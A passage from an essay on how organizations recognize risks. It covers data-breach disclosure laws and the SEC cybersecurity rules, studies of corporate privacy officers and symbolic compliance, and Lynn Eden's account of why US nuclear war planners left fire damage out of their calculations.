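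Kamiya and colleagues found that after an attack, companies were more likely to increase the board's attention to risk management, and chief executives' bonuses fell. But Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) found that companies whose boards had a technology committee reported more breaches than others, particularly when the committee was new. The number of reported breaches is a poor measure of a board's oversight, because companies that expect trouble may be more likely to set up a committee, and a committee may find breaches that would otherwise stay hidden.

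### Law, losses or publicity

Breach notification laws are a better test than the Year 2000 problem because states adopted them at different times. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by 6.1 percent on average. This effect on crime is modest, and it could come from notified customers cancelling their cards rather than from companies improving their security.

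Ashraf and Sunder (2023) came closer to measuring companies' behaviour in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* They found that companies became less risky for shareholders after state disclosure laws took effect, and attributed this to managers taking more action on security. The comparison between states probably makes the measured effects too small, because many companies in states without a law already had to obey another state's. For example, a national retailer with customers in California had to obey California's law from 2003, wherever it had its headquarters.

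Researchers at a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed a small group of chief security officers for *Security Breach Notification Laws: Views from Chief Security Officers* (2007). The officers said that breach notification laws had raised awareness of security at every level of their organizations, and that news of other companies' breaches helped them argue for more resources. The officers had wanted that attention, but their account is better evidence than the SEC lawyer's recollections of the Year 2000 release, because they spoke only a few years after the change.

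Losses alone explain little about which risks institutions recognize. Citicorp created an executive post after losing $400,000, while banks treated much larger annual losses from credit card fraud as a routine expense. Publicity mattered in both the Citicorp and Target cases, and a reporter revealed the Target breach before the company did. Without notification laws, though, publicity would have depended on whether a reporter happened to find out. Most plausibly, the laws made a steady stream of incidents public, the press made a few of them famous, and executives responded to the threat to their customers and their own jobs. Nobody has managed to measure the three influences separately.

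### The SEC's rules and the campaign against them

State laws protect the people whose data a company loses, but investors had to rely on general rules about materiality and on SEC guidance until July 2023, when the SEC (2023) adopted rules specifically for cybersecurity. Its chairman, Gary Gensler, compared losing millions of files to losing a factory in a fire. The commission voted 3 to 2, with both Republican commissioners against the rules, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Disclosure Rules for Cybersecurity Incidents and Governance and Key Takeaways* (2023).

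The rules require a company to report a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, not of discovering the intrusion. If managers find a break-in on the first of the month and conclude on Monday the fifteenth that it is material, the report is due that Friday. The attorney general can allow a delay for national security or public safety. The company must also describe in its annual report how it handles cybersecurity risks, how the board oversees them, and what role and expertise its managers have. These annual disclosures correspond closely to two signs of recognition, a risk owner and reporting to the board. But the rules require companies to describe their processes "if any", so a company with no process can comply by saying that it has none.

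In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV tried to use the incident rule against one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink. The gang announced that it had complained to the SEC that MeridianLink had failed to report the attack. Companies did not have to file such reports until the following month.

In April 2026 five financial trade associations asked the SEC to repeal both duties. In their letter, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they object that no other type of risk has a similar requirement and that descriptions of a company's defences could help attackers. *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) summarizes the case against the four-day report, which is that companies may have to file it while they are still fighting the intruder and can then be sued over details that turn out to be wrong. The associations would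 have companies disclose cybersecurity under the general rules, like any other material risk.

In the letter, the associations also complain that companies' disclosures have come to resemble one another, partly because companies adopt the processes that the rule covers and copy their peers. The associations have an interest in repeal and give no count to support this. If they are right, however, the rule has changed what companies do as well as what they write, which was hard to establish for the Year 2000 release. These changes may not improve security, since a company that copies a competitor's committee structure may be going through the motions that Slayton described.

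The SEC has become less willing to go to court over cybersecurity disclosure. In October 2023 it sued SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach government agencies, and its security chief, Timothy Brown. The suit alarmed security officers because it targeted one of them personally. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) records that the agency dropped the case in November 2025 and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* reports that lawyers still expect the agency to scrutinize companies' cybersecurity disclosures.

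The SEC is reviewing these rules. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments on all its company disclosure rules, aiming to remove immaterial information (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists the yearly cybersecurity disclosure among the items that Commissioner Mark Uyeda would simplify. In June banking groups were still campaigning against the incident rule while asking Congress to keep a law that lets companies share threat information confidentially, as Pape reported in *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (2026). The SEC took up executive pay first. In November it proposed changes that WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes as the biggest to the pay disclosure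 rules since 2006.

Computer security has more sources of support than the Year 2000 programmes had. If the SEC repealed its cybersecurity rules, the state notification laws and the security officers would remain. Because new breaches keep happening, executives also continue to see why they pay for security.

### Harms that companies can learn from

Those reminders come often because computer crime is common. Companies can learn from one another's breaches, as banks hoped to learn from shared loss data, and insurers can begin to set premiums. Sharing this experience does not help with a single event that strikes every company at once.

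Companies also have to be able to trace the harm. When thieves use stolen cards, banks can look for a shop where all the victims recently paid, so they often discover a breach before the retailer does. A breach of medical records may leave no such trail. If a patient loses a job years later because an employer saw a diagnosis, neither of them may know where the information came from, and the hospital's record of losses won't include the harm.

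Finally, someone has to survive the incident with the means to act on its lesson. Target could pay for its breach, replace its executives and hire a security chief. The shipping company Maersk came closer to losing those means in June 2017, when NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine, spread through its network. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018) reports that the program wiped all but one of the roughly 150 servers that held the map of Maersk's network and the list of who could use it. The servers backed each other up, but Maersk had not planned for losing all of them at once. The surviving server was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the attack.

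## Ownership and symbolic compliance: privacy

A company can know about a danger and have the means to deal with it, yet do nothing because nobody is responsible for it. This was true of privacy in the early 1990s, when the management scholar H. Jeff Smith studied how seven American companies handled personal information. Some had no policy on it, and others ignored the policy they had. One middle manager told Smith that top executives rarely asked how a new use of data would affect privacy. If anybody worried about it, the manager said, it was a few mid-level colleagues who didn't usually know the right answer and would "just try something".

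Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to advertise to customers based on their prescriptions. The marketing department earns the revenue, the programmers build what marketing asks for, and the lawyers check whether any statute forbids it. Each department can do its job well without anyone asking how a customer would feel if an advertisement for HIV drugs arrived in the family's post. A privacy officer has the time and a reason to ask, and perhaps a budget to find an alternative. The directors also know whom to question if something goes wrong.

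But appointing an owner can also give everyone else an excuse to stop worrying. That may be why traders at some banks policed themselves less after their bank appointed a chief risk officer. Whether a privacy officer protects anyone depends on what the rest of the company does. Researchers who interviewed privacy officers reached very different conclusions from a researcher who interviewed engineers.

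### What leading privacy officers reported

The privacy profession's association grew from about 100 members in 2000 to more than 12,000 by 2013. American privacy law was still a patchwork of statutes for particular industries, so new legislation did not explain the growth. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, asked privacy officers what did explain it. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) reported the American results, and *Privacy in Europe* (2013) added Germany, France and Spain.

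Bamberger and Mulligan asked academics, lawyers, regulators, campaigners, consultants and journalists to name the leading privacy officers, then interviewed those officers, usually for about two hours. Nearly all worked at large companies. Bamberger and Mulligan told the law professor Daniel Solove that the project eventually included more than 100 interviews in five countries, some with regulators and with engineers at the same companies. This method is good for finding out what the most respected officers do, but it was not intended to describe companies in general.

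The American officers said that statutes set only a minimum. Their companies also tried to meet customers' expectations, which changed as the technology did. Several outside pressures made executives care about meeting those expectations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, a power broad enough to cover conduct that no privacy statute mentions. From 1995 it held public workshops on online privacy, inspected websites, publicized bad practices and brought cases. Breach notification laws exposed companies' mistakes, and campaigners and reporters publicized more of them.

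The officers described two arrangements as essential: a privacy officer senior enough to take part in major decisions, and a network of trained employees in the departments that built and sold products. One company had 20 people who worked only on privacy and 300 more who dealt with it in their own business units. At another company, managers had to take new projects through privacy "checkpoints".

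### Stricter law, weaker officers

European law was more comprehensive than American law, but European privacy officers did not have more influence. In Germany the leading officers resembled the Americans. In France and Spain they had lower standing, spent most of their time on legal requirements and had little to do with product design. All three countries were applying the same European Union directive, so its text cannot explain the difference.

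Bamberger and Mulligan think that how companies handled privacy depended on who had to work out what the law meant. The French regulator required companies to register their databases and gave them increasingly detailed guidance on doing so. The Spanish regulator publicly punished companies that broke formal requirements. Companies in both countries mainly needed someone to follow instructions. German regulators gave advice and negotiated codes of practice with whole industries, which left companies to work out the details. German law also required companies above a certain size to appoint an independent data protection officer, and works councils, which represent employees, pressed companies on privacy too.

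The German officers were confident that they complied with the law, while French and Spanish officers often said that full compliance was impossible. A French officer with experience of the other countries suggested that the Germans used "compliance" to mean running a sound programme, and the others used it to mean meeting every formal requirement. If so, the Germans may have been more confident partly because their definition was easier to meet.

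The European interviews took place between 2010 and 2012. In 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive and applied the same rules directly in every member state, so the contrast between the countries may be smaller now.

### How a vague duty can make an officer powerful

Bamberger and Mulligan conclude that American privacy officers gained influence because the law was ambiguous, and not in spite of it. Their argument has six steps:

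1. The law sets a broad aim, such as avoiding unfair practices, without listing the steps that would satisfy it.
2. A regulator enforces that aim, and its idea of what is unfair changes with technology and public expectations. A company can therefore get into trouble while obeying every written rule.
3. Senior managers cannot find out what to do by reading the law. They need someone who can judge what regulators, customers and campaigners will object to next.
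4. That person has to learn this outside the company. The American officers spent about half their time with government, advocates and other privacy officers.
5. Managers cannot easily get this knowledge elsewhere, so they defer to the officer. One officer's bosses asked for "a wonderful privacy program" and left the officer to decide what that meant.
6. The officer uses this standing to have privacy considered early, while a product is still cheap to change.

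Ambiguity alone cannot be enough. The law was at least as vague when Smith did his study, and he blamed that vagueness for the neglect. The change came soon afterwards, when the FTC took up online privacy. A vague duty that nobody enforces gives managers a reason to wait, so the argument relies heavily on an active regulator. Germany also fits the argument imperfectly. German officers may have had standing because the law required companies to appoint them, and a comparison of four countries cannot separate that from the effect of ambiguity.

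The final step in the argument, that an officer's standing affects how products are designed, is based largely on what officers said about their own influence. Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge that they did not set out to measure how well any company protects privacy.

They gave Solove one example of a company changing its behaviour. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Several years later the company fought the US National Security Agency in a secret court over demands for customer data. The law had not changed in between, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more authority and resources and set up a human rights programme.

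In 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search customers' incoming email on behalf of American intelligence agencies, and that Yahoo's security team had found the program without knowing what it was. Yahoo called the report misleading. If Reuters was right, executives at a company with a strong privacy staff could still bypass the people whose job was to object.

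### What engineers reported

Ari Waldman, a law professor and sociologist, wondered why so many products seemed to ignore privacy if privacy officers had so much influence. When Pokémon Go came out in 2016, for example, players who signed in through Google unknowingly gave the game full access to their Google accounts, including their email. The developers called this an error.

Privacy officers do not write software, so *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018) studied the people who do, drawing on interviews with forty technologists and lawyers in 2016 and 2017. Many engineers thought privacy meant telling users how a company would use their data, or simply encrypting it. Several had never met anyone responsible for privacy. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case during a five-minute talk. Some companies had the checklists that privacy officers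 had described, but many engineers were unaware of them. A programmer who had worked at start-ups and larger companies said there were "a thousand things to do" and that privacy never got done because it wasn't essential to success.

Google set up a privacy team in 2010 after several failures. Former employees told Waldman that the team concentrated on security and had little contact with engineers during product design. It reviewed products at the end, as did the legal and marketing departments. One former employee remembered a manager saying, "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

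Outside lawyers had a narrow view of their job too. One said she wrote privacy policies for the FTC to read, because nobody else read them.

Waldman does not claim that his sample represents all engineers. He found about a third of his interviewees through other interviewees, and almost all of them wanted some anonymity, so nobody can check their accounts against their employers' records. He also found that companies that had faced strong action from regulators were better at building privacy into their products. This supports Bamberger and Mulligan's view that enforcement is important, though Google had also faced an FTC case and its former engineers were unimpressed.

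### When structure and daily work come apart

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 how an organization can have an impressive formal structure that barely affects its daily work, a separation sociologists call decoupling. Organizations adopt many offices and procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help. A school, for example, needs qualified teachers, an approved curriculum and a timetable to be accepted as a school, but the head may rarely watch a lesson. Close inspection would reveal gaps between the curriculum and the teaching, and forcing teachers to follow the curriculum exactly might make lessons worse. It is easier for everyone to assume that the teachers are doing their jobs.

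Decoupling can happen without anyone being dishonest. A privacy officer can write a sensible policy while engineers elsewhere in the company work to a deadline that leaves no time to implement it.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, went further and argued that such structures can change what the law means in practice. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) sets out her theory and applies it to privacy. Edelman's main case was job discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define it, so personnel managers and company lawyers had to decide what employers should do. They tended to treat the law as a risk of lawsuits and responded with written policies, training, complaint procedures and diversity officers, which companies copied from one another.

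An employee with a grievance then took it to the company's complaint procedure, where its staff decided how the law applied. If the employee sued, the company could point to the procedure in its defence. Judges at first only mentioned these arrangements, later treated them as evidence of fair treatment, and in some cases accepted their existence as sufficient. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence to some sexual harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the company's procedures. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", because the companies the law was supposed to govern had helped decide what it required.

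Edelman starts from the same vague law as Bamberger and Mulligan but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Bamberger and Mulligan even support their view that ambiguity makes organizations think harder about the law by quoting a book that Edelman co-edited. Both sides agree that vague law gives the company's own specialists power to interpret it, but they disagree about whom those specialists will serve. An officer on the company's payroll may go beyond the statute if worried about losing customers' trust, or stop once the paperwork is in order if worried about lawsuits.

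Some of these structures do have real effects. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined three decades of records from 708 American workplaces. Diversity training did little by itself to bring more women and Black employees into management. Workplaces that made a person or committee responsible for progress improved more, and training worked better there too. This is some of the best evidence that ownership matters. But a company can measure this kind of progress by counting its managers, and it has no similar count of how well it protects privacy.

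### When a regulator accepts the symbol

Facebook's case shows how Edelman's last stage can happen in privacy. In 2012 the company settled an FTC case by agreeing to run a privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data without their permission. The data came from as many as 87 million people, but the public did not learn the scale until 2018.

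The theory does not fully fit this case, because the FTC eventually decided that the programme was inadequate. In 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion and ordered the company to create an independent privacy committee of the board, review every new product for privacy risks before launch, and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify compliance every quarter. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had broken this order too, and cited an assessor who had found gaps in the new programme.

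Lawmakers may also be writing companies' existing practices into new statutes. Waldman argues in *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* that this explains why more than fifty recent American proposals for general privacy laws looked alike. Most combined individual rights with internal compliance work such as impact assessments. The similarity is weaker evidence than the Facebook case, since legislators could have copied the European regulation or California's law instead. In his 2020 article, Waldman considered the process in privacy law incomplete and still reversible.

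### Why both sets of interviews can be accurate

Bamberger and Mulligan looked for the most respected privacy officers and found people with real authority. Their American findings rest on nine of them, by Waldman's count. Waldman interviewed working engineers, including some at start-ups with little or no privacy staff. Both studies' results would make sense if a few large companies have strong privacy offices and most companies have weak ones or none.

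They could also both be right about a single company. A privacy officer might persuade the board to adopt a strict policy that the engineers building the mobile app never hear about, so the officer and the engineers would describe the company differently. Waldman notes that some of the officers owed their jobs to an FTC case against their employer. A regulator can easily confirm that a company has hired an officer, but would find it much harder to tell whether the officer changed a product.

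Both groups may also misjudge the privacy office's influence. Officers may overestimate how widely their instructions are followed. Engineers may miss influence that came before their own work began, such as when the privacy office persuades executives to drop a product. To settle the matter, researchers would need to follow many products from proposal to launch and record what changed after privacy staff got involved. Companies have the records for such a study but little reason to share them.

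For *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman conducted 125 interviews and spent time in companies' design meetings. The law professor Paul Ohm, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, describes how companies limit even committed privacy staff. In the "access trap", for example, employees do not object to most problems because they fear managers will stop inviting them to meetings.

### Plans for disasters that nobody knows how to manage

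The companies in Waldman's interviews mostly knew how to protect privacy better. An engineer can collect less data or delete it sooner. But for some dangers, the responsible organization has no workable method, even though regulators and the public still expect a plan. The sociologist Lee Clarke called the resulting plans "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999).

One of Clarke's cases is the oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez, which ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and lost about 11 million gallons. Alyeska, the oil company consortium that ran the port, had a plan for a spill of 8.4 million gallons, which it described as highly unlikely. Alyeska promised to have equipment at the scene in about five hours. The barge meant to carry the equipment was under repair and unloaded, and took more than twice that long to arrive.

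That delay is ordinary decoupling, and a better-run company could have avoided it. But Clarke's main point is that the barge would have made little difference even if it had arrived on time, because nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from a spill that large in open water. The planners had treated a huge spill as a bigger version of the small ones they knew how to clean up. The plan did help reassure people that tankers could use the sound safely, and Clarke thinks this kind of reassurance is the main purpose of fantasy documents, though the people who write them often believe in them.

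A fantasy document is harder to detect than an ignored privacy policy, because staff may follow it carefully and rehearse it every year. A reader has to ask whether anyone has made the plan work against a danger of the same kind and size. The same question applies to frontier safety frameworks, in which AI developers describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities. If a plan has no record of success, its detail should give little reassurance until someone has tested its main assumptions. The missing record does not prove that the plan will fail, since every new method lacks one at first.

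### How to tell substance from symbol

The most revealing fact about a risk owner is whether they can stop a launch. It helps to ask when the owner last stopped or delayed a product, who tried to overrule the decision, and what happened next. An owner who has never refused anything may be powerless, or may have fixed problems so early that they didn't need to refuse. Comparing the first design with the finished product can help show which.

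Timing matters for the same reason. Engineers can act on a privacy review in the first month of a project, but after a review in the last week they can usually only add a paragraph to the privacy policy. The owner also needs enough staff. Twenty reviewers who each work 220 days a year have 4,400 working days. If the company makes 10,000 product changes a year, they have less than half a day for each, so they have to let most changes through or rely on trained people in the product teams.

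A director could also pick ten engineers at random and ask them whom they would call about a privacy problem. Several of the engineers Waldman interviewed could not have answered. This test takes little effort, and the privacy office cannot easily prepare for it.

Finally, it matters what the company counts and what outsiders inspect. The amount of personal data that the company has deleted, or decided not to collect, is better evidence of privacy than the number of employees who have completed privacy training, which is weak evidence. An assessor who checks only that the company has a review process will miss failures that they could find by examining its products. None of these tests is conclusive, and a company that knew about them in advance could learn to pass some of them.

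### The privacy office and AI

Privacy officers have been taking on AI work for about a decade. In 2016 Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that officers were already dealing with machine learning, fairness and data ethics. In a 2024 survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, 69 percent of chief privacy officers said they had acquired responsibility for AI governance. The association's members are probably more active than the average company, but the trend is clear enough. Privacy offices already keep inventories of data and assess new products, so executives can assign them AI governance without creating a new department.

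New rules encourage this. On 1 January 2026, California began requiring many businesses to assess the privacy risks of certain activities, including the use of automated systems for important decisions such as hiring. The assessment must involve the employees who will handle the data, which might help with the lack of contact that Waldman found. An executive will have to vouch for the assessments when companies start reporting them to the state in 2028.

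National Public Radio reported in May 2025 that Meta, which has one of the largest privacy offices, planned to use AI to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of privacy and other risks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex problems. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the company had laid off more than 100 people from the group that did these reviews. Automation could free the remaining reviewers to spend longer on difficult products. It could also turn the review into a formality, since the team that wants to launch the product supplies the answers and could learn which ones pass.

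A privacy office is well placed to notice that a hiring program treats applicants unfairly or that a chatbot reveals someone's medical history. It is less likely to notice dangers that involve no personal data. For example, an assessor who asks whose data a model uses and whether those people consented may find nothing wrong with a model that can help someone make a pathogen.

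## Organizational frames: why nuclear war planners left out fire

Careful, well-funded experts can leave out a danger they know about if their standard methods don't account for it. In the fullest study of such a case, *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford sociologist Lynn Eden tried to explain why American nuclear war planners left out fire. Fire devastated Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, yet for more than half a century the planners who matched weapons to targets counted only the damage from blast.

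### Two ways a bomb destroys a city

A nuclear explosion produces a blast wave, a sudden rise in air pressure followed by violent winds, which crushes buildings or knocks them over. Its intense heat also ignites paper, wood and furnishings over a wide area, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines and stoves. If enough fires start at nearly the same time, they can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm, which draws in hurricane-force winds that feed the flames.

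Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton bomb, about 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. Within tens of minutes, a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles, a much larger area than the blast would wreck, according to the summary in Burr (2004), *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, which researched weapons effects for the Pentagon, estimated that fire damage reaches two to five times as far from the explosion as blast damage (cited in Burr 2004). Eden's own "very conservative estimate" was that fire doubles the damage.

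Planners who ignored fire asked for more weapons than they needed. Suppose one bomb's blast destroys everything within 2 miles (about 12.6 square miles) and its fire destroys everything within 3 miles (about 28.3 square miles). Ignoring gaps and overlaps, a planner who counts only blast would order nine bombs to destroy an industrial region of 113 square miles, although the fires from four would be enough. The nine bombs would also kill far more people in the surrounding area than the planner expected.

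### How planners came to measure blast

Eden traces the neglect of fire to habits that predate the atomic bomb. American air doctrine in the Second World War favoured precision bombing of the factories and rail yards that kept the enemy fighting. High explosives suited that aim, so analysts learned to predict which buildings the blast would knock down. The British bombed whole cities at night and came to rely on incendiary bombs. Karl Weick's review *Whole World on Fire* (2005) attributes the American preference for precision bombing partly to opposition to bombing civilians and the army's tradition of marksmanship. American bombers later burned Tokyo and other cities too, but the analysts kept using the methods of precision bombing in the nuclear age.

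After the war, American survey teams studied the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *Book Review on Fire*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Brode (2005) writes that the teams were told to measure the effects of blast, and that some complained that fire damage got in the way. Harold Brode, a physicist who spent the first decades of his career studying blast, also notes that civil engineers helped develop the early targeting methods but that no comparable experts on fire took part.

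By the early 1950s Air Force analysts were giving each type of target a "vulnerability number". The full code combined a number for how hard the structure was to damage, a letter for whether pressure or wind threatened it more, and a factor that adjusted for the longer-lasting blast of bigger bombs. Even a planner who didn't understand the physics could look up the code for a steel-framed factory and calculate how close a given bomb had to explode to wreck it. Eden calls this a knowledge-laden routine, meaning a standard procedure with specialist knowledge built into it.

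The code gave war planners no way to record fire damage, even if they knew that a district of wooden houses would burn. An analyst calculating a computer centre's annual loss expectancy could at least enter a guess about fires.

The routine was part of what Eden calls an organizational frame, an organization's settled view of what counts as a problem and as a solution. In the "blast frame", the problem was to knock down particular structures, and the solution was a bomb with a high chance of doing so. *Response to My Critics* (Eden, 2006) describes an officer briefing an audience on the percentages of targets that the war plan would destroy. When someone asked how many people the plan would kill, the officer replied, "What we're talking about here is counter-military operations", and continued the briefing.

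### How fire came to look unpredictable

Planners needed data on blast, so researchers designed the nuclear tests of the 1950s to provide it. Before a test in Nevada in March 1953, they made a house highly fire-resistant to see what the blast alone did to it. John Lewis, who planned such tests for the Defense Department, explains in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire* that researchers also separated experiments on ignition from experiments on blast, to stop one effect from complicating the other. Most of the structures they tested were simplified models that did not resemble Japanese buildings. Lewis recalls that fire damage "faded in importance" as the test results replaced the data from Japan.

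The one significant early attempt to calculate fire damage failed. The analysts did not distinguish between mass fires, which start in many places almost at once, and fires that spread from a few starting points. Wind, rain and gaps between buildings can easily change the course of a spreading fire, so the analysts concluded that fire depended on too many variables to predict.

Weick calls what followed a self-fulfilling prophecy. Officials decided that fire was too unpredictable to be worth studying and funded research on blast instead. Only knowledge of blast improved, which seemed to confirm that fire was unpredictable by nature. William Ocasio's theory of attention in companies helps explain why the planners did not notice, since the figures they worked with never included fire.

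### Officials who objected

Some analysts and officials did recognize the importance of fire. In 1952 analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research organization, wrote that a five-megaton bomb would probably cause a firestorm as far as four miles away. In 1960 a new joint targeting staff drew up the first unified plan for nuclear war. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates, presidential science adviser George Kistiakowsky, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, objected that it counted only blast. Burke wrote that "it is certain that there will be many firestorms". He also complained that the ruined facilities at Hiroshima would not have met the plan's standard for destruction.

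The targeting staff dismissed the idea in a June 1961 study, which said that firestorms "may or may not occur". The study gave Nagasaki as an example of a city where one had not occurred. Eden thinks one did, and cites the physicist Theodore Postol, who argued that the sides of Nagasaki's valley had acted like the walls of a fireplace.

The head of the Air Force's bomber command directed the targeting staff, and none of the three officials held that post. Gates left office in January 1961 with the rest of the Eisenhower administration. Burke had opposed putting the Air Force in charge of the plan, which may have made his objection easier to dismiss as rivalry between the services.

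### How fire nearly entered the war plan

In the late 1970s Brode shifted his research from blast to fire. Earlier researchers had treated the weather as a major obstacle to prediction, but Brode argued that a mass fire creates its own winds and so depends much less on outside conditions. He and his colleagues calculated how many fires would start from the bomb's heat, how many from blast damage, and how far they would spread. In 1983 Brode and Richard Small told the Defense Nuclear Agency that fire predictions could be "as reliable as corresponding blast damage predictions".

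Brode also expressed fire damage in vulnerability numbers, so planners could add it to their calculations without learning a new system. Weick thinks this is why the work got further than earlier research on fire. But officials kept asking for another year of study. In 1988 Brode received a letter indicating that fire predictions were still a long way off, according to an exchange of letters in Physics Today (2005). Then the Soviet threat receded, budgets shrank, and officers who knew the work moved to other posts.

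In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the targeting staff's deputy director, cancelled the research. He did not believe fire was predictable, and he saw no need to measure it because the planned attack was already devastating. "To my mind, fire is gravy", he said. Eden reported in Physics & Society (2005) that in October 2004 the war plan still left out fire damage to targets and nobody was working to add it.

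### Was fire really predictable?

Zimmerman (2005), a physicist who reviewed *Whole World on Fire* for *Physics Today*, disputes that planners were wrong to leave out fire. He points out that nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. He also thinks that Eden's Pentagon example exaggerates the importance of fire because the bomb explodes too low. The height that gives similar blast effects rises with the cube root of a bomb's power, so a bomb 20 times as powerful as Hiroshima's should explode about 2.7 times as high as that bomb did. That is nearly 5,000 feet, compared with 1,500 feet in Eden's example. Brode replied that a low explosion made sense for destroying the Pentagon's underground floors.

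Zimmerman maintains that the blast from a bomb of about 20 kilotons does damage further away than the fire, and that maps of Hiroshima confirm this. But *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015) says that fire damage at Hiroshima extended well beyond the damaging blast. Which reached further probably depends on how badly a building has to be damaged to count. In any case, Zimmerman agrees that bombs of more than about 100 kilotons are mainly incendiary weapons, and notes that the physicist Hans Bethe explained this in *Scientific American* in 1950. Zimmerman's point about small bombs therefore cannot explain why planners also left out fire for large ones.

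Frankel and colleagues offer a stronger physical explanation. They write that planners left fire out because it was hard to quantify, although they had a reason to include it, since each weapon would then count as more effective. The military spent years trying to build a tool that could predict fire damage to particular targets, and these efforts "were all judged failures". (An air force that wanted a larger arsenal would have had the opposite incentive, but Eden also rejects the idea that such interests explain the neglect.)

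The disagreement is partly about how accurate a prediction has to be. Frankel and colleagues accept that analysts could make a meaningful statistical estimate of how much fire adds to overall destruction. They report that most methods for predicting blast assume flat, smooth ground, which no city has. Unless the errors for fire were much larger, the planners' tolerance of this error for blast supports Eden's view that their habits mattered as well as the physics.

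Other evidence counts against Eden. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, a catalogue of their papers, lists many studies of fire that the government's civil defence office paid for in the 1960s. By 1967 the office was holding its fifth annual meeting of fire researchers. Fire research therefore had money in at least one part of government, yet these researchers did not produce a method that the war planners would use. Eden answers that the researchers who thought firestorms unpredictable modelled fire on too small a scale. Many of them were also working on a different problem, how to protect people in shelters and put fires out.

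### Momentum and moral disgust

In *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* (2006), the historian of technology Thomas Hughes prefers momentum as a broader explanation than frames. An organization's equipment, trained staff and procedures keep it going in the same direction unless something pushes it hard. Eden replied that momentum and frames are very similar ideas. Momentum explains why blast analysis continued for so long, but frames better explain why Brode made progress by putting fire into the planners' own code.

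Hughes also suspects that planners found firestorms too horrible to think about, or feared that the public would turn against nuclear weapons. Eden considered both possibilities and found little sign of either. The planners did not seem sensitive about fire and did not expect the public to see their calculations. But she mostly studied people well below the top of the military, and acknowledges that senior officers might have felt more disgust.

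### What evidence would settle the question

The best test would be a comparison with other countries. The British air force had relied on incendiary bombs, so if Eden is right, its planners should have tried harder than the Americans to calculate nuclear fire damage. If the physics was the obstacle, they should have tried and failed, or given up for the same reasons as the Americans. Eden asked historians about Britain and retired generals about Russia but did not get a clear answer.

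Researchers could also test the blast and fire models on wartime bombings that neither team used to build its model. If the fire model's errors were no larger than the blast model's, the difficulty of predicting fire damage would be a poor reason for leaving it out. Eden accepted Brode's and Postol's physics while others still disputed it, and she concedes that it could be wrong.

The treatment of electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude explosion that can damage electronics, helps somewhat to explain why planners left out fire. The pulse surprised American scientists in a 1962 test. Frankel and colleagues report that the Pentagon paid for several attempts to predict the damage to specific targets, then classed it as a "bonus effect" outside the main calculation. The wartime preference for precision bombing cannot have created a prejudice against an effect that nobody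 expected in 1962, so the difficulty of prediction evidently mattered. Fire was most likely neglected because it was harder to predict than blast to begin with, and decades of spending on blast made the difference much larger.

### Inability, concealment and indifference

An organization can leave a known danger out of its decisions because its tools cannot represent that danger. This differs from concealment, in which people hide evidence of a danger, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests, and from indifference, in which people understand a danger and choose not to act, like the small firms that knew about the Year 2000 problem and planned to do nothing. An investigator can expose concealment, and a fine may overcome indifference, but neither gives nuclear war planners a way to calculate fire damage.

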